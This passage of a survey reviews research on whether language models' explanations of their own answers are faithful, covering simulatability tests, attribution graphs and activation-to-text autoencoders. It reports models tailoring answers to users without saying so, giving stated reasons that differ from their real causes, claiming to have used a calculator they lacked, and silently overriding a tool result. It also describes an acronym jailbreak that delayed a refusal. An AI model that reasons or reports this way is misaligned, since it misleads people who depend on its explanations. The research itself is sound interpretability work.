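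A simple rule also does well on this test. Naming the suggestion as the cause whenever the answer agrees with it scores 0.76 to 0.89, because a model rarely arrives at a wrong suggested answer on its own. But the user can already see whether the two agree. On a harder test that uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, the rule does no better than chance, while the trained models could still tell whether the suggestion had caused the answer. Qwen3-8B still made mistakes on about one reply in six. Training on user suggestions alone made attribution worse for other kinds of information, so a developer would need training examples of each kind that their application supplies.

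### Planted cues and ordinary prompt defects

Most real prompt defects, such as outdated documents, ambiguous instructions and contradictory examples, are unlike a sentence about a Stanford professor in an exam question. Chua and Evans acknowledge that their tasks are artificial, and it isn't clear which way this biases the results. A model might mention an instruction more readily than a cue because it is trained to follow instructions, or it might mention an ordinary sentence less often because nothing about it stands out.

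In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used a setup closer to a working application. They gave 15 open-weight models material that revealed a user's views, such as emails, notes or browsing history, then asked about contested issues such as a county vote on resettling refugees. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. On all 15 models, the reasoning was less likely to include a decision to tailor the answer when the text came from a tool. Such a decision was also less likely to appear when the model had to infer the user's preference from raw material than when a summary stated it outright.

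Each question had two opposed sides, so some answers would match the user's views by chance, and in those cases the model had no tailoring to report. If models used what the tools returned less than they used user messages, chance matches may account for part of the gap between the two. The result is still a concern for applications that retrieve documents, because a model's reasoning may be least informative about the material that developers most need to check.

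Gema and colleagues also told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer. How often the models followed the user's views without saying so had depended on whether those views came from a tool or a user message. The instruction narrowed this gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models followed views from user messages without saying so more often than before, so the instruction had made them less open.

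A developer who relies on a model's explanations can run the planted-cue test on their own application. For the lamp bot, they could insert a known fault, such as a worked example that accepts an outlet lamp, and run a set of customer messages several times with and without it. They would then ask the bot to explain its replies and fill in the table of influence and mention, including the messages where the example made no difference. If the bot names the example in 12 of 20 cases where it did make a difference, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. This range is narrow enough to tell whether asking the bot is nearly useless, but too wide to compare two models with similar rates.

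## Experiments that test whether an explanation predicts the model's behavior

The lamp bot tells a customer that they can return a lamp bought 12 days ago because the limit is 30 days. If the bot does decide this way, it should refuse to let a customer return the same lamp after 40 days. A developer can check that prediction without knowing what caused the first answer. Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer, either a person or another model, predict what the model will do with related inputs. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". That would be a poor rule, but if the explanation is accurate, a reader can predict every refusal, including the unnecessary ones.

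Observers often guess right without an explanation, because many small changes leave the answer as it was. Researchers therefore have the observer predict twice. The first time, the observer sees the original input, the model's answer and the changed input. The second time, the observer also sees the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible and call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain:

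NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.10/0.30, or about 0.33, so the observer makes a third fewer errors. A rise from 90% to 93% gives almost the same score, 0.30, though it changes far fewer predictions. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

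### Eighteen models and seven datasets

Mayne and colleagues turned rows from six existing datasets into short descriptions. They had each model use these to make a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave the company, and explain its answer. The changed input was another row from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as age and salary. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one group or another. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of inputs, for a total of 7,000. Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, acted as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results.

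Explanations from each of the 18 models made the predictors more accurate. Depending on the model being predicted, accuracy was 64% to 75% without the explanations and 70% to 82% with them. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table lists this gain for ten of the models, along with the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Normalized gain | All five predictors wrong |
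|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Model size mattered only among the smallest models. The gain rose with each increase in size across the six Qwen models, but Gemma 3 4B had the highest score, and the commercial families showed no clear trend. More reasoning effort helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly but didn't help GPT-5.2. So a developer has little reason to expect the most expensive model in a family to give more predictive explanations.

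The subject of the question made a bigger difference. Averaged over models, the gain was 42.8% on the diabetes data and 6.0% on Moral Machines, where explanations from all the Gemma models made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% there, although its overall score was 33.7%. A good average therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's explanations will help in a particular application.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" when all five predictors get the changed case wrong after reading it. In one such dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight on and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, so the sex of the victims predicts its choices much better than the principle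 does. Each answer came from a single run, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The misleading rates probably overstate the harm, because the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before they read the explanation, and some of the cases may simply have been hard. Models also answer inconsistently, which explains some of the errors, but most of the shortfall has other causes. The researchers ran two models repeatedly and worked out how well a predictor would do if it always knew each model's most common answer. The gain would have been 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, far above what the explanations achieved.

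The models' stated confidence somewhat indicated how much their explanations would help predictors. For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 16.8 percentage points when the model reported high confidence and by 8.9 when it reported medium confidence. The other commercial models showed the same pattern, but across all the models combined, high confidence was not associated with more correct answers.

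### Explanations written by other models

A sensible explanation of why a patient might have heart disease could help a predictor even if another model wrote it. To test whether the source matters, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer to the same question. The gain fell in every family, by as little as 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 and as much as 4.3 for GPT-5. They conclude that models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks. The Gemma models write no hidden reasoning before they answer, so their advantage can't come from rereading it.

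In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was a mixture of low pay, junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for the changed record, which had a longer tenure and more education. All five predictors were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

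The advantage of a model's own explanations is small. The GPT-5 models had a gain of 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7%, nearly nine tenths as much, with explanations from other model families.

A model's explanation can also fit its later answers even if the model had no access to how it reached the first one. The outside model was explaining its own answer, using its own views about why people leave jobs. A model that has learned to associate short tenure with leaving will probably use that association both when it answers and when it explains, so its explanation will fit its later answers.

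A stricter test gives the outsider the same evidence about the model's behavior. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behavior and each other's. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did after training on the same data. The researchers note that an earlier study of the same two models found a self-prediction advantage on planted cues, and they can't explain the difference. Whether models have privileged self-knowledge is still unsettled, but in practice a second capable model can supply most of what a self-explanation does.

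### The fading signal in planted-cue tests

Mayne and colleagues designed their measure because they expect other tests to stop working as models improve. A planted-cue study can use only the cases in which the cue changes the answer, and a study of faulty reasoning can use only cases with faults. Better models produce fewer of both. Suppose a cue changes 100 of 500 answers from one model and 10 of 500 from its successor. Ten cases are too few to estimate how often the model's explanations acknowledge using the cue, and all ten changes could be due to chance. The measure from Mayne and colleagues should still work because even a perfect model should change its diagnosis when a patient's test results change in a relevant way.

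The argument is sound, but planted answers still influenced all eleven models that Dhoot and colleagues tested, so the signal hasn't faded yet. Developers also start with a failure, so they don't need a supply of them as some researchers do.

Simulatability tests may also become less informative as predictors improve, because better predictors need explanations less. Explanations raised the accuracy of the three open-weight predictors by 11 or 12 percentage points, but raised that of GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash by only about 5. The normalized gain, calculated from the paper's accuracies, is still larger with Qwen3-32B as predictor (0.34) than with GPT-5 mini (0.24).

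### People as predictors

All five predictors were language models, and people may get less from the same text. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, a normalized gain of about 0.05. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

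The participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question, but not when the question changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. A persuasive detail could even make predictions worse. One explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. A developer who reads the lamp bot's reasons and feels sure what an edit will do should probably write the prediction down before running the test.

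### Tasks with more than two answers

With only two possible answers, a predictor mainly has to judge whether the answer will change. Predictors tended to expect too many changes. When the model's answer had stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. Some of the gain may therefore come from text that makes the first answer seem unlikely to change, whether or not it reveals the model's reasons. That would fit the good results from other models' explanations.

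Mayne and colleagues also tried three-choice questions about social stereotypes, with "can't answer" as one of the choices. The gain was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for each model in the main experiment. The subject matter may partly explain the smaller gains, since gains were also low on Moral Machines.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used questions whose answers are phrases from a passage. They gave GPT-5 mini a small open-weight model's answer to one question about the passage and had it predict that model's answer to another. The table gives the increase in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, across three models.

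| What the predictor received | Increase |
|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence with the highest attribution score | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| An after-the-fact explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| A fluent rewriting of the attribution result | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The word or short span with the highest score | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A developer using attribution scores should apparently read whole sentences rather than isolated words, and read them in the original rather than in a model's summary. The figures for stated reasoning need more caution. In both examples printed in the paper, the reasoning discusses the subject of the second question, so it may partly give away the answer. Llama's reasoning also added 24.0 points to predictions of Llama's own behavior and an average of 18.2 to predictions of the other two models' behavior, which suggests that most of its value came from what it conveyed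 about the passage.

Stated reasoning does not always predict behavior better, either. For the Qwen models, Mayne and colleagues found that the explanation in the reply was more predictive than the reasoning before it, though the reasoning was about five times as long. The best choice seems to depend on the task.

### Unexpected behavior on open-ended prompts

The work of Karvonen and colleagues is closest to debugging. They ran models 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An investigating model looked for odd behavior, then tried 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measured how often the behavior occurred after each.

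Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies (87%). When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, it was wrong in 1 of 30. The obvious fix, adding a comment explaining the parameters, still left about 73% of replies wrong. In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call because it had been told to write "NO other text". Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing.

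Karvonen and colleagues then turned these edits into claims about their effects, for example that renaming the parameters would change Gemma's account of the range. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. They asked two Qwen models to explain their own odd behavior and gave the explanations to five predictors. The predictors did no better with the explanations than they did from reading the original exchange. When the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently named specific edits and were often wrong.

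This is the strongest evidence against relying on Mayne and colleagues' result for debugging. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference may lie in the tasks. A patient record has about a dozen labeled features, so an explanation that names the two or three that mattered covers many possible changes. A long prompt has far more features, and an explanation of a mistake may leave out the one the developer is going to edit. Judging by their replies, the models also treated their mistaken answers as correct, so they had little reason to mention the parameter names.

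Asking a model directly whether an edit would change its answer was no better. On questions with a planted opinion or cue, Qwen3-8B answered yes at least 99% of the time, whether or not removing the cue changed its answer, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered no. Training on tens of thousands of edits whose effects had been measured improved both models considerably, but only to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the exchange without any special training.

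That suggests a low-effort way to choose between edits. The developer can show a strong outside model the prompt, the bad reply and a proposed edit, then ask whether the edit will change the behavior. When predicting Gemma's behavior, Claude Opus 4.8 was right on about 73% of the edits that changed it and 74% of those that didn't. The test left out edits with middling effects, so ordinary edits would be harder to judge.

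### Predicting behavior without reporting the cause

An explanation can support correct predictions of a model's behavior even if it is wrong about the cause. Suppose a model predicts that employees will leave if they hold junior positions, but the explanation given is low pay. In the data, junior employees are usually badly paid, so an observer who believes the explanation will mostly predict the model's output correctly. But if a manager acted on the explanation and raised one junior employee's salary, the model's prediction for that employee wouldn't change.

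The design of the main experiment makes such cases hard to detect. Mayne and colleagues chose real rows because editing a single feature can produce records that don't occur in practice, such as an executive on less than $3,000 a month. Real rows make the test realistic, but they also keep together the features that usually occur together. A developer instead changes one line of a prompt and leaves everything else the same. That line is usually part of the instructions, which stayed fixed in this experiment while the record changed. A high gain is therefore better evidence about how a bot will treat the next customer than about what a new instruction will do.

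### Sarkar's argument that these are not explanations

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, objects to the word "explanation". When a user asks a model to explain its output, the model runs again and generates more text by the same process. Sarkar argues that this second run has no access to the facts needed for a true account of the mechanism, such as which weights and activations produced the first output, so it can't report them. Requesting the answer and the explanation together makes no difference. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe.

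The paper's example is two New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and appeared in legal databases. ChatGPT had generated this reply just as it had generated the citation, and the reply was no more reliable.

The results from Mayne and colleagues don't refute this argument, because a text can predict what a model will do without describing how the model does it, just as people can predict one another's behavior from stated reasons without knowing anything about the neurons involved. But Sarkar's claim of impossibility is too strong. When a model explains an answer in the same conversation, it uses the same weights and can draw on internal values computed for the prompt and the answer. Some of the relevant information is therefore available, though the model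 may not use it to report causes. Zhou and colleagues also successfully trained models to name what had changed their answers, which would be hard to explain if such reports could have no connection with the causes. Reasoning written before the answer differs from a later explanation because the answer may depend on it.

This argument gives developers a good reason to ask a different question, because "Why did you say that?" tends to elicit a justification. Sarkar suggests that a system should instead offer arguments for and against its answer, and label them as such. The lamp bot's developer could ask it for five sentences in the prompt that might have led it to answer yes, and for an edit that would test each one. The developer doesn't have to trust the bot's answers, because running the edits will test them.

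### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, agree with Sarkar that models lack access to the process behind their outputs, and describe self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful. They also doubt many of the usual tests of faithfulness, partly because models are sensitive to wording and format. They propose also judging explanations by actionability, meaning whether an explanation helps people make better decisions and take effective action.

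They present this as an addition to faithfulness, not a replacement, because an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". The paper contains no experiments. Its position is also somewhat inconsistent, because it recommends treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate rather than as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning, and an argument can be useful whether or not it influenced the model's output.

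The safety condition is too strict for debugging, because a developer can test an edit on copies of the prompt before any customer sees it. The condition makes more sense for a doctor, who has one patient and can't try the treatment twice. The lamp bot's explanation leaves out the customer's "I assume", but it may still lead the developer to reread the policy, notice that it never mentions outlet lamps, and add "Outlet sales are final." If the bot then answers correctly across a range of customer messages, the explanation was useful. If it doesn't, the developer has lost a few test runs and can try another edit.

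## Measurements inside the model

Changing 30 days to 45 in the lamp bot's returns policy shows whether the reply depends on that number, but not how the number gets from the policy into the reply, or what else in the model makes that number more likely. To find that out, someone with the model's weights has to measure what the model computes between the prompt and the output.

Two methods make such measurements readable. An attribution graph shows which internal features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. A natural language autoencoder turns a single activation into a few short paragraphs. Much of the evidence for both comes from Anthropic's case studies of its own models.

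### How an attribution graph is built

Language models contain attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and MLP layers (for multilayer perceptron), which process the information at each token. A single neuron in an MLP layer usually responds to many unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons would be hard to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLP layers with units they call features. Write xₗ for the model's activations at layer l. The features at that layer are

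aₗ = JumpReLU(Wₗ xₗ)

where W is a table of learned weights and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The features at layer l and all earlier layers then add up to an estimate of what the MLP layer would have produced. Training makes this estimate as accurate as possible while penalizing active features, so only about a hundred are active at any one token, out of as many as 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. One might respond to Texas, and another might make the model more likely to name a capital city.

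The replacement model uses the features in place of the MLP layers. On a small 18-layer model, the best version had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. Even so, the gap is too large for explaining a particular reply. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms that make up the difference and copy the attention patterns from the original. These changes force the output to match exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

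Fixing the attention patterns also makes the direct influence of one feature on another a simple product:

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature, and w is how much the target's input rises per unit of that activation. Suppose a feature for the "30" in the lamp bot's policy has an activation of 5, and each unit adds 0.6 to the input of a feature that promotes "30" in the reply. The edge between them then has a weight of 3. If a feature for shop returns in general has an activation of 2 and an effect of 0.5 per unit, its edge to the same target has a weight of 1. In this invented graph, the policy supplies three quarters of the target's input, but the weaker edge remains if the developer deletes the policy.

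Real graphs are much bigger. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software prunes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains 20% less of the behavior. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so researchers group similar features by hand to get a diagram that fits on a page.

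### Interventions on the original model

A graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to test it on the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The graph had one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku itself, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

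This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that had only memorized "Austin" as the word that goes with Dallas would not be expected to switch to Sacramento. Some of the other checks are weaker than they look, because the intervention technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which makes some of the internal effects agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important test.

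### Success on about a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. When a graph worked, a trained reader could often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in one to two hours, though testing that picture could take longer. Anthropic similarly estimates, in its summary of the research, that prompts of only tens of words take a few hours of human effort, and a support bot's prompt may run to thousands of words.

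The graphs have two gaps that matter a lot for debugging prompts. They can show what information moved from a line of the prompt to the reply, but not why the model attended to that line, because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model. They also contain only active features, so if a model ignores an instruction, the features that should have responded may be missing. Tan and colleagues found that neglect of relevant words was the most common pattern in real failures, so the second gap will come up often.

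A second graph can help identify features that are missing from the first. In one case, a user gave Haiku a phrase whose initials spell "bomb" and asked how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word, started to answer, and refused only after its first sentence. The graph showed that Haiku had produced the letters separately, without representing the word they formed, but it didn't show why Haiku failed to refuse once it had written the word. The researchers compared the graph with one for a direct request, which Haiku refuses, and saw that features for making a bomb were inactive at that point. Switching one of them on could make Haiku refuse immediately.

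They also noticed that features for the start of a new sentence contributed to the eventual refusal, and guessed that a prompt forbidding punctuation would delay it, which it did in the example they give. They had used an internal measurement to correctly predict the effect of a prompt edit, which is what a developer needs to do. But much of the effect seemed to pass through attention, which the graph leaves out. Later work has extended the graphs to attention layers, but Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, point out that this work doesn't separate computations spread over several attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer.

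### Automatic labels

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates most of the work of reading a graph. The system uses the model's own neurons, so it doesn't need a trained set of features. For each neuron in the graph, it records which prompt tokens the neuron's activation came from and which possible next tokens the neuron made more or less likely. It then clusters neurons that are similar in both respects. One language model proposes labels for each cluster, and another uses each label to predict the cluster's scores. The system keeps the label that gives the most accurate predictions.

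On eight groups of neurons from the Dallas example, automatic labels for what a group responded to averaged 0.774, and a human expert's labels averaged 0.779. For labels of a group's effect on the output, the automatic labels averaged 0.812 and the expert's averaged 0.648. The comparison gives the automatic system an advantage because it kept the best of 20 attempts for each group, as judged by the same predictor that produced the final scores.

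A test on a safety failure is closer to debugging a prompt. A user in a rush complains that Llama 3.1 8B gives "the most ridiculous advice" and mentions five pills left over from breakfast. The model sometimes recommends taking all five at once. An earlier project had produced more than 150 variants of this message, and the rate of harmful advice across them ranged from 0% to 88.5%. Arora and colleagues traced a graph for every variant, sorted the neurons into 20 clusters, then switched clusters off or doubled their activations while the model answered the original message. Without any intervention, 28% of its replies gave harmful advice.

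| Automatic label | Neurons | Harmful replies, cluster off | Harmful replies, cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |

The "safety redirect" cluster responds to the word "pills", and the "ridiculous" cluster responds to the word "ridiculous". A developer could conclude that the user's complaint makes the model less careful, which isn't obvious from reading the message. But the graphs came from a large set of reworded prompts with known failure rates. Someone with such a set could look for the same effect by comparing the variants with and without "ridiculous", although the graphs also describe what the word does inside the model.

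The labels still need checking. The researchers concluded that the "urgent medication reminders" cluster probably helps the model follow instructions in general. If so, switching it off prevents the harmful advice for a reason that has little to do with medication. The researchers also chose the number of clusters by hand. ADAG saves a lot of reading, but they didn't estimate how often its graphs explain a behavior, so there is no newer figure to compare with the "quarter" from 2025.

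### Influence and computation

Even a complete and correctly labeled attribution graph would not fully describe the model's computation, as Bushnaq and colleagues argue about their own graphs. A full explanation should work as an algorithm that takes the prompt and produces the output, but nobody can calculate the output from an attribution graph without running the original model. An edge gives the strength of one node's influence on another for one prompt, but not the function that connects them. In the lamp bot's graph, the developer couldn't use the weight of 3 on the edge from the policy to predict what happens if the activation behind it doubles. The influence might double too, or other parts of the model might cancel the increase.

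The weights in these graphs can also be wrong. Many graphs use gradients, which have the same weakness here as in scores for parts of a prompt. If an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, gradients tend to understate the effect of removing that token's information.

Bushnaq and colleagues are trying to find the missing functions by splitting a model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple pieces. So far they have done this for a model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In one test, they edited a single piece by hand to change how the model completes emoticons. Although they had picked this task because it looked easy, ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the change with fewer side effects. They still consider attribution graphs a useful basic picture of how information flows.

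Experiments also suggest that the highest-scoring nodes in a graph may not be enough to produce the output. In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) held the top 3, 5 or 10 nodes at amplified values in Gemma-2-2B and made small changes to the prompt, such as adding a neutral opening. The model's next token stayed the same only 31% to 50% of the time. A direct search for neurons that preserve the output found sets that kept it the same about 92% of the time, and these sets averaged 1.5 neurons on film reviews. However, that search fixed neurons at 6.5 times their highest recorded activation, which may be strong enough to force an output that they ordinarily have little to do with.

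### Stated reasoning compared with circuits

Researchers can use attribution graphs to check a model's stated reasoning without planting a cue. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in Haiku. When asked for a calculation involving the square root of 0.64, Haiku wrote that the root was 0.8, and the graph showed it working out the root of 64. When asked for one involving the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of any calculation. In the third case, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Haiku's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine.

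The researchers confirmed this by changing the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning always changed to reach the new figure, while in the square root problem it kept reaching the correct answer. A developer could also run this test without access to the weights. The graph additionally shows that the model worked backward from the hint, but not why it used the hint at all, because that depends on attention. The researchers also knew roughly what to look for, which made their task easier than investigating an unexplained failure.

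In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to automate such comparisons. Tracing every token of a long piece of reasoning takes too much memory, so their method, CIE-Scorer, picks a few tokens from each sentence, giving priority to those where the model was uncertain and where a different choice would have changed what followed. It traces a small graph for each sentence and compresses it into a list of numbers. It then makes a second list from the model's activations while processing the sentence, to summarize what the sentence expresses. If the two sequences of lists differ by more than a threshold, the method classifies the reasoning as unfaithful.

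| Questions | CIE-Scorer | A language model that reads only the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0% | 52.9% |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0% | 61.1% |
| Mathematics | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Biology | 78.0% | 70.2% |

These accuracies are for reasoning by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An earlier method that traces all the tokens ran out of memory on the logic and biology questions, even on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

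The results are promising, but they measure agreement with human annotators. The annotators couldn't see inside the model, so they looked for visible signs of unfaithful reasoning, such as steps that seem to justify an answer chosen in advance. They would probably have labeled reasoning faithful if it looked sound but concealed its real cause, and the method would be marked wrong for flagging it. Training on these labels also determines which differences between the two sequences count, so a large distance isn't a direct measurement of a mismatch.

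The detector gives a developer a single score for the whole piece of reasoning. A high score would be a reason to distrust the lamp bot's account of its decision, but it wouldn't point to the customer's "I assume". The developer would also need labeled examples similar to the application's own. When Shen and colleagues trained the detector on one subject and tested it on another, it worked well for some pairs of subjects but usually poorly when either subject was mathematics.

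### Turning activations into text

A newer method avoids graphs altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of the same model. One is the model under study, which stays as it is. The second, the verbalizer, receives one activation from the first and writes a description of it. The third, the reconstructor, gets only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The two trained copies share one goal, to make the rebuilt activation ĥ as close as possible to the original h:

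minimize the average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns this by ordinary training on pairs of descriptions and activations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with more reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect. The finished systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions miss 20% to 40% of the variation.

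This goal does not require a description to be readable or true. Without preparation, early versions sometimes produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer also learned to write plausible accounts of a model's thoughts before it got any reward for accuracy, so a convincing description is weak evidence on its own, as with the dead salmon.

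Several tests support the descriptions. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction, so the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words, not in a hidden code. During training, the descriptions also got better at conveying facts that the researchers knew the prompt implied, such as a user's occupation, though some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one test. The researchers point out that a language model that read the whole prompt would probably do well on these tests too.

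Editing a description is a more demanding test. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, along with related words, and rebuilt activations from both versions. They then took the difference Δ and added it to the model's real activation at that point:

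h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. The edit succeeded about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, including one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on this model.

A second experiment addresses the objection that adding "mouse" to an activation might just make that word more likely, whether or not the model had been planning a rhyme. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit contains nothing about odd numbers, so the description must have captured something about how the model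 represented the reward. However, the model's behavior on this prompt is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### English prompts and Russian replies

The method's most useful result for debugging came from a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another language when the prompt was entirely in English. In one case, the model still replied in Russian after the researchers removed an obvious possible cause by changing "vodka" to "champagne" in the user's message.

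Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then read descriptions of the activations along the prompt. References to Russian appeared before the word "vodka", and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker writing in English. The researchers counted mentions of languages in five such conversations, each of which had switched to a different language. The language of the eventual reply came up repeatedly, long before the model began to write in it. Other foreign languages hardly came up, so the verbalizer wasn't just mentioning languages at random.

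A fixation this strong, based on so little evidence, suggested a fault in training. Perhaps someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for signs of the user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers searched the training data and found examples like this.

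A developer with only the prompt could have deleted one phrase after another without finding the cause, because it wasn't in the prompt. An instruction to answer in English might have hidden the symptom, but the malformed examples would have gone on affecting other prompts. The case also shows how readings can help trace a model's behavior to its training, which scores and self-explanations rarely do. Here, the readings suggested what to search for in the training data, and the search turned up the malformed examples. The paper doesn't describe retraining the model without those examples, which would have directly tested whether they caused all of the switching.

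In another case, the two internal methods supported each other. A user asked Opus 4.6 to calculate a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated the answer before calling the tool and later relied on that result. An attribution graph confirmed this. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they outweighed the features for the tool's 92. The descriptions took less work to read, so they were a good way to form a hypothesis before testing it with the graph.

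### False details in the readings

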